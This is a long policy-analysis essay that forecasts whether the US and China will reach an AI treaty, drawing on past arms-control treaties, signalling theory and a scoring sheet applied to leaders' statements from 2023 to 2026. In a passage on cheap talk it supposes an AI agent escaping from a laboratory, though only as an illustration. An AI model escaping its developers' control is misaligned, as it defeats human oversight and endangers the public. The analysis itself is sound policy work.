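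The agreement had few formal means of checking compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* describes a planned twice-yearly dialogue to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Evidence about the theft itself came from private security companies. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites a study by the security company FireEye of 182 intrusions into US targets, which found that intrusions fell steadily before the agreement and dropped to nearly zero after it. *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (Segal, 2016) reports that intrusions by the Chinese groups FireEye tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

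Those numbers probably overstate the agreement's effect. Much of the fall came before September 2015, while Xi was bringing military hackers under central control for his own reasons. The count also leaves out undetected intrusions. FireEye itself found that Chinese hackers had entered at least two US companies in 2016, and a US official told Fortune (2016) that Washington was not ready to declare full compliance. By November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency considered China "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he conceded that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015 (Reuters, *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*).

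Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. China may never have meant to stop, and used the agreement to gain credit while it moved the work to more skilled hackers who were harder to catch. Or it may have stopped while relations were good, and started again once US tariffs and investment restrictions left it little to gain. Meanwhile, a hotline between the two governments was working by August 2016. For a forecaster, the incident channel could likewise work well but provide very little evidence of whether either side is holding back.

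### The cases side by side

The table shows the situation before each treaty was signed, or before the attempt failed. "Not at issue" means the outcome of the talks did not depend on the matter.

| Case and result | Leader's statement | Means of checking | Prior domestic law | Industry support | Scientific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946: failed | Yes, 7 months before proposal | Disputed | Secrecy law, during talks | Not at issue | Yes, that control was feasible |
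| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963: joined | Yes, 8 weeks before | Each side's own instruments | No | Weapons laboratories opposed | Yes, on detecting most tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: joined | Yes, 28 months before | None | No | Not at issue | Yes, on the dangers |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987: joined | None in public | Reported production and trade | Partial, 1978 | Yes, 12 months before | Partial |
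| INF Treaty, 1987: joined | Yes, 6 years before | On-site inspection | No | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993: joined | Yes, 20 months before | On-site inspection | Old stocks only | Yes, 40 months before | Not at issue |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997: US stayed out | Yes, 7 weeks before | Reported emissions | No | Mostly opposed | Yes, 1995 |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001: rejected | Yes, 1998 | Disputed | None on inspections | Drug companies opposed | Disputed |
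| Cyber commitment, 2015: partly kept | Yes, 9 days before | Private companies' reports | Indictments and sanctions powers | Companies were the victims | Not at issue |

A leader had publicly backed action in four of the five successes and in all four of the other cases, so a leader's statement alone is almost no help in predicting whether a new case will succeed.

Industry support best separates the treaties that succeeded from those that failed, though only four of the cases would have placed heavy duties on private companies. The leading companies backed the two that succeeded (Montreal and chemical weapons), while much of the affected industry opposed the two that failed (Kyoto and the biological protocol). Two cases in each group are too few to establish certainty, so we can apply Laplace's rule, a standard correction for small samples that adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary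 "no" to each group. The estimated rate of industry support is then 3/4 for treaties that succeed and 1/4 for those that fail, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Companies may also endorse a treaty because they already expect one, as DuPont partly did. In that case, their support is less of a cause of the treaty, but it can still be good evidence that one is coming.

A mutually accepted means of verification was in place in four of the five successes and in one of the other four cases, Kyoto. With the same correction, the ratio is about 2. The Biological Weapons Convention, the one success without such a means, covered weapons that one side had already decided to give up.

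Even successful treaties rarely followed domestic laws on the same subject. The test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty mainly restricted weapons that governments themselves controlled, so a president could carry out most of their terms without a new law. The two treaties that regulated companies are better comparisons for AI, but they differ in timing. US regulation came nine years before the Montreal Protocol and almost six years after the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The lack of a US law on AI is therefore weak evidence against a treaty. Scientific agreement is no better a guide, since it was stronger before Kyoto than before the more successful Montreal Protocol.

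The table has no column for one useful sign, a public concession on the disputed point by the government that had been blocking a deal. This happened in most of the successes. Khrushchev gave way five weeks before signature, the Soviet Union a year before the Biological Weapons Convention, and Gorbachev nine months before the INF Treaty. No similar concession came before the Baruch Plan or the biological protocol failed. The pattern is partly true by definition, because no treaty is possible until the reluctant side gives way. But the concession often came months ahead, and an observer could recognise it only by knowing what the disputed point was.

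### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are very few, and they are not independent. The same American president approved the Montreal Protocol and the INF Treaty within three months of each other. Hindsight also affects the choice of precursors, and several entries in the table could reasonably be different.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Five successes out of nine doesn't show how often proposals become treaties, because people remember the successes and the dramatic failures. Kimball and Boese note that Washington and Moscow traded arms control proposals in the early 1950s mainly to score propaganda points. None of those proposals is in the table. The failures in the table came unusually close to becoming treaties, so they probably had more promising signs than a typical failure. That would make the signs look less informative than they are.

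AI also differs from the technologies in these cases. Fallout from a nuclear test drifts across borders, and inspectors can count missiles. CFC producers could switch to a more profitable product, while a company that limits its frontier models has no obvious substitute. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to exploit, have military or intelligence value that neither the United States nor China is likely to give up. On that view, AI is unlike biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty without verification would be much harder to reach.

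Most of these treaties did not include both the US and China at first. China never joined the test ban and had no part in the INF Treaty. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, 12 years after that treaty opened for signature, and the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to a fund to help developing countries comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not bind both powers until more than four years after signing. At that pace, an AI treaty signed in 2027 would miss the 2030 deadline. A pact between two countries can take effect much faster. The INF Treaty was in force less than six months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed it.

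## Telling costly signals from cheap talk

In the historical cases, a leader's public support barely helped distinguish success from failure, so a forecaster needs a way to judge which statements reveal what a government will do. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name signalling theory.

A government that does not intend to cooperate on AI still has reasons to say it does. Its rival may slow down or relax an export control in response, and other countries may think better of it. It may also hope to avoid sanctions, which was probably part of Beijing's reason for the 2015 cyber commitment. A statement is cheap talk if a government loses nothing by making it or abandoning it. Sincere and insincere governments will both make such a statement, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A costly signal is an act or statement that would do an insincere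 government too much harm to be worthwhile.

### What a bluffer would not pay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into one of its largest AI data centres for a year. If the offer convinces its rival, the rival will relax its chip export controls. A government that plans to break any agreement would gain $4 billion from a few months of easier access to chips. A sincere government would gain $10 billion, because it would also get an agreement it wants.

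| Cost of the offer | Would a bluffer make it? | Would a sincere government make it? | What the offer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| $6 billion | No | Yes | The government is sincere |
| $12 billion | No | No | Neither makes the offer |

The offer separates the two kinds of government only if it costs between $4 billion and $10 billion:

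bluffer's gain < cost of the signal < sincere government's gain

In practice nobody outside the government knows these gains, so the offer only partly separates sincere governments from bluffers. If the offer costs $6 billion, a sincere government might make it with probability 0.8 and a bluffer with probability 0.2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4 for sincerity.

The ratio for an agreement is lower, because a sincere government can still fail to get one. Suppose the government is certain to be sincere if an agreement is coming, and has a 40% chance of being sincere if none is. The probability of the offer without an agreement is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.44. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.44, or 1.8, which raises a forecast of 12% to 20%. Even a signal that every sincere government sends and no bluffer does would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

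### Four ways to pay

Political scientists usually start from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal credible. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise that will lose them support at home if they don't follow through. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover, for example by mobilising troops. Both reveal what a leader already wants, but tying hands also makes it more damaging to change course later.

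In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he noted that this logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops works as both kinds of signal at once, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning. Bluffing is possible in his model, so a costly act is good evidence of intent but not proof.

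Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more mechanisms by asking when the government incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | When the government pays | If it keeps its word | AI example from CSET |
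|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | It pays anyway | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | It pays anyway | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | It can recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

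Costs that a government pays whatever it does later may not make the most important AI promises credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive US government would gain more from being believed than a restrained one would, because it would avoid a preventive attack and could then dominate its rivals. If the gains in the data-centre example were reversed, with $10 billion for the bluffer and $4 billion for the sincere government, any cost high enough to deter the bluffer would also deter the sincere government.

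The same problem could affect a treaty that limits training. A government that plans to cheat gains more from the treaty than an honest one, because it gets a lead as well as its rival's restraint. Accounting for chips would still be useful in that case because it could expose cheating, rather than because it is expensive.

A penalty for breaking a promise can distinguish governments that intend to keep it from those that don't, provided the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating. Patell and Guest doubt that public disapproval would be enough, since American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Quek cites Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that such disapproval was crucial in any of them.

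Patell and Guest suggest a material penalty instead. The US could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the US broke its commitment. Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. An amount of computing power that seems large now might also look trivial to a country with much more powerful AI.

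Small costs may add little credibility with any audience. In 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a fictional country was to carry out a threat, on a scale from 0 to 6. With three of the mechanisms, a threat that cost 2 out of 10 was no more credible than a free one. With reducible costs, however, the average score rose from 3.11 for a free threat to 4.04 at a cost of 2 and 4.95 at a cost of 10. Free threats scored from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the question described them, a wider gap than a high cost produced for any mechanism except reducible costs. The study tested threats of war rather than promises to cooperate, and the respondents weren't diplomats.

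### When free statements inform

Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. If their interests are identical, the sender can reveal everything and be believed, but if they are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing useful (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*). When their interests partly coincide, the sender can credibly say only which range the truth lies in, and the messages become more informative as the interests become more similar.

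For example, suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory. The government there knows how serious the accident is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely. A second government must choose how strongly to respond and wants its response to match the seriousness. The first government wants a response 10 points weaker, to avoid embarrassment. Each government's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants.

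The second government can't trust an exact number, because the first would understate every accident. But it can trust a report that the accident is "minor" (below 70) or "serious" (above 70), and it responds at the midpoint of the reported range, 35 or 85. For an accident of exactly 70, the first government wants a response of 60, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers to say "minor" and above 70 "serious", so its reports are honest even though nobody checks them.

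Up to five levels of warning would be credible if the governments' wishes differed by only 2 points, but no warning would be credible if they differed by 25 or more.

Warnings over the incident channel therefore probably deserve some trust, since both countries lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. Statements in favour of limits on frontier AI deserve less trust, because each country might gain if the other accepted limits and it did not. Even an honest warning is mainly evidence about the accident and only weak evidence about whether a treaty is coming.

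### A scoring sheet for AI diplomacy

A forecaster can apply this theory to a new statement with five questions. A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Is the promise in writing? | 1 |
| Do both governments' readouts include it? | 1 |
| Does it name an act, an official, a budget and a date? | ½ for each |
| Would reversing it be visible and expensive? | 1 if outsiders would notice, and 2 more if it would be expensive |
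| Does it restrict the speaker's own companies? | 3 |

The first three questions are about whether the promise is clear enough to break. A government that promises "responsible development" can do almost anything and claim to have kept its word. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen scores zero on the first two, because the written statements don't mention it.

The last two questions are about whether a signal is costly, so they carry more points. Some reversals are easy to notice, as an atmospheric nuclear test would have been after Kennedy's 1963 pause on such tests. A government loses money and political support when it restricts its own companies, and an agreement on frontier AI would have to include such restrictions. Voluntary company pledges don't count, because the government gives up very little.

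The total, out of 10, gives a rough likelihood ratio for an agreement:

| Score | Likelihood ratio | A forecast of 12% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1 | 12% |
| 2½–5 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 5½–8 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 8½–10 | 2.5 | 25% |

The top ratio is for the perfect signal in the data-centre example. The others are guesses that a forecaster should revise after scoring a few dozen statements. The ratios apply to statements and policies, not to steps that any treaty requires, such as formal negotiations, which can be much stronger evidence.

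Suppose both governments say in their readouts that they "reaffirmed the importance of AI safety". That scores 2, and the forecast should stay where it is. Now suppose both governments publish a text under which a named official on each side will require developers to report large training runs from 1 September 2027. The text includes no budget, and either side could withdraw with few consequences, though outsiders would notice. It scores 1 + 1 + 1½ + 1 + 3, or 7½, which would raise the forecast to 20%.

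The score measures whether a government means its promise, not whether the promise is relevant. A strict and expensive ban on AI in nuclear command could score 7 without restricting how companies develop models. In that case, the forecaster should use a lower ratio than the table gives. A low score is not evidence of bad faith. Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was sincere, even though the US gave up little.

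### Misread costs, reversals and secrecy

Outsiders can easily misread why a government takes a burdensome step. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives the example of a government that evacuates civilians as a precaution but appears to be preparing for war. Patell and Guest see a similar risk in AI. If the Pentagon tightened its rules for secret AI weapons to reassure rivals, those rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

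Domestic rules are especially easy to misinterpret. China already bars unregistered AI models from its market, according to Lawfare, and requires companies to meet state content and security standards to register. This is a real restriction on Chinese companies, but Beijing has reasons to impose it whether or not it wants a treaty. If a government would probably have imposed a restriction anyway, a forecaster should not count it as evidence that the government wants a treaty. The rule could still make a treaty easier to carry out, which bears on China's ability to comply.

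CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see costs differently from governments. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how costly a signal is to the government sending it, then watch how the other side responds, because a sincere concession won't bring an agreement much closer if Beijing or Washington mistakes it for a trick.

Leaders also reverse themselves, and often leave themselves room to do so. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments rarely tie their hands when they commit to go to war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 includes flexible language that can let members stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. He doesn't claim the same is true in other areas, but a government that fears its rival will cheat on an AI treaty would also want a way out.

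A forecaster should therefore read the exit clause before giving the two points for a commitment that is hard to reverse. An easy exit makes the promise less credible, but it may also make both governments more willing to sign, so it should be less of a concern when forecasting whether a treaty will exist than when forecasting whether it will work.

A state's intentions can change even if the text doesn't. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models assume these intentions are fixed, but officials leave and those who stay change their minds. Forecasters should therefore review a score at least once a year and whenever a new leader takes office. Points given for one leader's word should be removed when that leader leaves office, but points for a law can stay until the legislature repeals it.

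Secrecy is the hardest problem for the sheet, because governments may make their real concessions in private. Patell and Guest treat private assurances as a classic case of cheap talk, though they think sustained contact gives a rival some evidence of intent. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes Germany privately telling Russia its position, at no explicit cost and with little of its reputation at stake. Russia still learned something from it, which should be impossible under most theories of signalling. Outsiders also did not know at the time that Reagan had decided in 1987 to support strong limits on CFCs.

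A lack of public concessions should therefore lower a forecast less than it would if governments announced every concession. In the data-centre example, a year without an offer would lower the forecast from 12% to about 5%. If half of all such offers stay secret, a year without a public one should lower it only to between 9% and 10%. But governments can't hide a law that companies have to obey, so if no such law appears by the expected date, the forecaster can count its absence in full.

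## Statements by the US and Chinese leaders

American and Chinese presidents met six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and one or both sides made a promise about AI at most of those meetings. Forecasters can use the scoring sheet to compare these promises if they know the wording, who published it and what happened afterwards.

### From Woodside to Busan

President Biden and President Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, so the idea behind the incident channel is three years old.

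The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The day before, *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) reported that US officials had ruled out a joint statement or any other "deliverables". Even so, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls.

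Two former US officials interpret that response differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing really found the danger abstract, because Chinese companies were more interested in applying AI than in building a system that could match humans at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested in such systems or so unaware of their risks. China's greater willingness to discuss AI risks in 2026 probably reflects a real change of mind if Sullivan is right, but it may be mostly a change of tactics if Remler is.

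In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only that decision, so an AI system could still help to detect a missile launch or advise a commander. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

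Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem particularly interested. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade deal when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises on fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. The two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks between Geneva and May 2026.

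### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May ended the two-year gap. Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had alarmed both governments, and the Los Angeles Times reported that their concern had prompted quiet discussions before the trip. A senior US official told reporters that the White House wanted a communication channel on AI but had not yet decided how formal it should be.

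The two sides then gave different accounts of the result. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. According to Xinhua, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The main American evidence for this agreement was a remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit.

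The White House left the promise of AI talks off its own list, which makes it easy for Washington to drop. Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about 18 weeks after the summit. Biden and Xi had made the same promise at Woodside.

### The September texts, line by line

That first session was part of a round of trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

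Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet late on the evening of 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
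| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The sentences in the two texts come in the same order and mostly use the same words, so officials almost certainly drafted them together. This is the clearest progress since May, when only China had put the promise in writing. The texts also meet the Manifold question's definition of a joint statement.

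Washington's use of "by" rather than "in" gives it slightly more freedom, since a meeting in October would have satisfied that wording. China's commerce ministry used a third wording, "before the end of November", in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. A meeting in December would be late under all three wordings.

The White House also reported that the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentions no such agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement matters little for a treaty, but it is a reason for forecasters not to treat one government's account of what "both leaders agreed" as confirmed.

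Both governments then explained how they wanted others to understand the deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Two days after the State Council published its text, a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the arrangement was closer to Washington's narrow approach than to the broad, multilateral one Beijing had favoured. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that the spokesman repeated China's support for a leading UN role and added that Beijing was willing to talk to Washington directly.

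China had therefore accepted a narrow two-country format while still preferring UN rules. It had also apparently agreed to discuss AI without discussing chip export controls, the subject its delegation had insisted on in Geneva. These concessions are small, but they concern the points that had blocked progress before.

Trump's own remarks were much less enthusiastic than the text. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that he did not want to "integrate" the two countries' AI programmes because he thought the US should keep its lead. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, citing the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he also said AI had taken up little of his time with Xi and that most of that discussion was about the new name.

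### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three American statements from the meeting are hard to reconcile with one another.

The first is Trump's remark to reporters that he and Xi were both very interested in AI but thought it would be positive to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. When someone asked what minimal safeguards would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported. Agreeing on undefined safeguards does not restrict what either government can do.

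The second is Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne gives two versions of it from the same CNBC interview. One is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The first version would forbid an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles on its own, while the second would probably allow it, because shooting down a missile is not a major operation.

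Even the stricter version does not define involvement, so an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine.

The understanding does not appear in the Chinese account or the written statements. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Beijing may well agree with Bessent, since his version is close to this principle. But human control was already part of China's position before September, so Xi's statement is not evidence of a new promise.

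The third statement is evidence against an agreement. At the APEC summit, Trump opposed both "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Opposing globalist regulation leaves room for a pact with China alone, but opposing "anything to control" the technology does not, if he meant that literally. In the same remarks, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He probably had no settled position, so each of these remarks is weak evidence.

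President Putin, who joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting, said the leaders broadly agreed that some uses of AI needed attention to prevent security threats. Sun had suggested in May that the Lima principle could extend to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Putin's remark is far too vague to count as a step towards that.

### Scores for the statements

The table applies the five questions from the scoring sheet. An act is something a government has to do, such as hold a meeting, so stating a principle like human control earns no points for naming an act.

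| Statement | In writing | Both readouts | Act, official, budget, date | Reversal | Restricts own companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside: hold talks on AI | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 3½ |
| Geneva: no promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lima: humans control nuclear use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Busan: no AI promise announced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing: hold talks on AI | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2½ |
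| Washington: dialogue and channel | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1 | 0 | 4½ |
| Shenzhen: Xi on human control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shenzhen: Trump on guardrails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shenzhen: Bessent on military AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Washington score includes half a point for a named official, because the Chinese commerce ministry identified He and Bessent as leaders of the dialogue. Without that half point, the total would be 4 and the likelihood ratio would be the same.

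No statement has scored above 5, and none restricts a company. Woodside scores higher than Lima on the sheet because people outside the two militaries can check whether a meeting took place but not who would decide on a nuclear launch. However, Lima is the only statement in which the two countries agreed in writing on how either should use AI, so a forecaster interested in military AI would reasonably rank it higher.

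The statements that advanced the relationship were those from Woodside, Lima and Washington. The Woodside statement led to the first official talks, the Lima statement produced the first shared principle, and the Washington statement added a date and a channel. The Beijing statement repeated the promise made at Woodside, but it was more than a formality because the US president had shown no interest in that promise before. The Shenzhen statement mostly repeated earlier wording, except for the military understanding, which would extend the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons if the governments ever wrote it down.

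The 12% starting probability comes from August 2025, so it already reflects Woodside, Geneva and Lima. Beijing and Washington are new evidence, but they should count as one signal because the September deal carried out and extended the promise made in May, and the same alarm about AI probably contributed to both. Applying a ratio of 1.3 once for the pair raises the forecast from 12% to 15%. Applying it twice would raise the forecast to 19%, but most of the difference would be double counting.

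Using the full 1.3 seems justified even though the promises only commit the two sides to talk, because a treaty between them would be very hard to reach without official talks, and none had taken place for two years.

The sheet has no line for a refusal, so Trump's opposition to regulation needs its own estimate. The probability that a president gives a speech opposing regulation in 2026 might be 0.8 if he will sign a treaty before 2030 and 0.9 if he won't. The ratio of 0.89 lowers the forecast from 15% to about 14%.

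### The November exchange and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the next round of the SI Dialogue took place in November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House's deadline apparently referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, a few sentences between Trump and Xi may have counted as the exchange. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had hoped for more, including an exchange of information about recent incidents and each side's safety practices. Neither the Global Times account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's CNBC interview mentions a separate round.

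Suppose the chance of a separate round by the end of November was 85% if a treaty is coming and 75% if not. Confirmation that officials met would then raise a 14% forecast only to 15%, because governments often hold such meetings without later agreeing a treaty. Confirmation that they did not meet would lower it to about 9%. Until either is confirmed, the forecast should stay at 14%. The first session took place despite the long delay after May, which is a reason not to treat a missed date as proof of failure.

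Bessent's descriptions of the agenda have broadened over the year. In May he spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By late September his possible topics included autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In November he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Of these topics, sharing test methods is the closest to the subject of a treaty on AI development. But the published Chinese texts mention only risks and benefits.

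The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. Bessent said around 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it "proposed" two days later. There has been no sign since that it has opened.

The two governments announced the channel without naming an agency to operate it, according to VietNamNet, and nobody has said publicly who will staff it. Triolo, the China technology specialist, told VOA that it would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He thinks its durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal what a laboratory's newest model can do, which each government wants to hide from the other.

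They also need to decide what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what kind of incident the channel would cover and what kind of notice it would involve. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Research accidents matter more for the forecast, because only a duty to report them could meet the working definition of an agreement.

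Bessent and He run the dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade talks. Both have regular contact and direct access to their presidents, which probably helped to get a text agreed within a week. But choosing them creates another risk, because a dispute over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks as well. The talks have survived one such dispute so far. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November and Beijing objected, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days later.

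The US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Neither government has announced a similar document for the AI channel. A signed memorandum with names and procedures would be a good sign that officials intend to use the channel. A joint exercise, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed before the Beijing summit, would be another.

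### What would count as movement in Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. The truce was due to expire on 10 November, but Mint reports that the two sides agreed to extend it by two months, so it has an urgent deadline, unlike AI. The US has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI is much more likely to come from the Trump-Xi meeting than from the summit's joint text.

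| Possible result in Miami | Score | Effect on a 14% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Another call for guardrails or human control | 0–2 | None |
| Both readouts include the military understanding | 2 | None |
| Both name the offices that will run the channel and give an opening date | 4½ | One point at most |
| Both promise to make developers report serious incidents, including in testing, from a fixed date | 7 | Rises to 22% |

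The second result would be real progress on military AI, but it would not affect the forecast because it concerns the use of finished models. The third would mostly carry out a promise that the forecast already includes, so its ratio should be much lower than the usual 1.3.

Only the fourth would be a large step towards a binding agreement on AI development. Trump would have to accept a rule for American laboratories as part of a deal with China, after saying that he opposes anything that would control the technology. In the arms control cases, a public concession like this by the reluctant side was one of the better signs that a treaty was coming. Such a concession is very unlikely in December, since the two sides have not even defined what counts as an incident.

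If the leaders do not mention AI in Miami, the forecast should barely change, because tariffs could easily take up the whole meeting. It would be more worrying if, by the end of March 2027, officials have not opened the channel and the SI Dialogue has neither met again nor set a date. The September promises would then look much more like those made at Woodside, which led to one meeting and then a two-year gap.

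## Chip export controls as a sign of US–China relations

Since 2022, tighter US controls on chip exports have been a poor guide to whether the United States and China will keep talking about AI. Chinese officials repeatedly raised the controls at the 2024 Geneva talks, and no other US policy on AI affects Chinese companies so directly. Because Washington also changes the controls often, forecasters may be tempted to treat each change as a measure of relations between the two governments.

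### What the controls cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, which cover the most powerful AI chips, the servers that contain them, and the equipment for making advanced chips. Companies need a licence to send these items to China. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that they also need one to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

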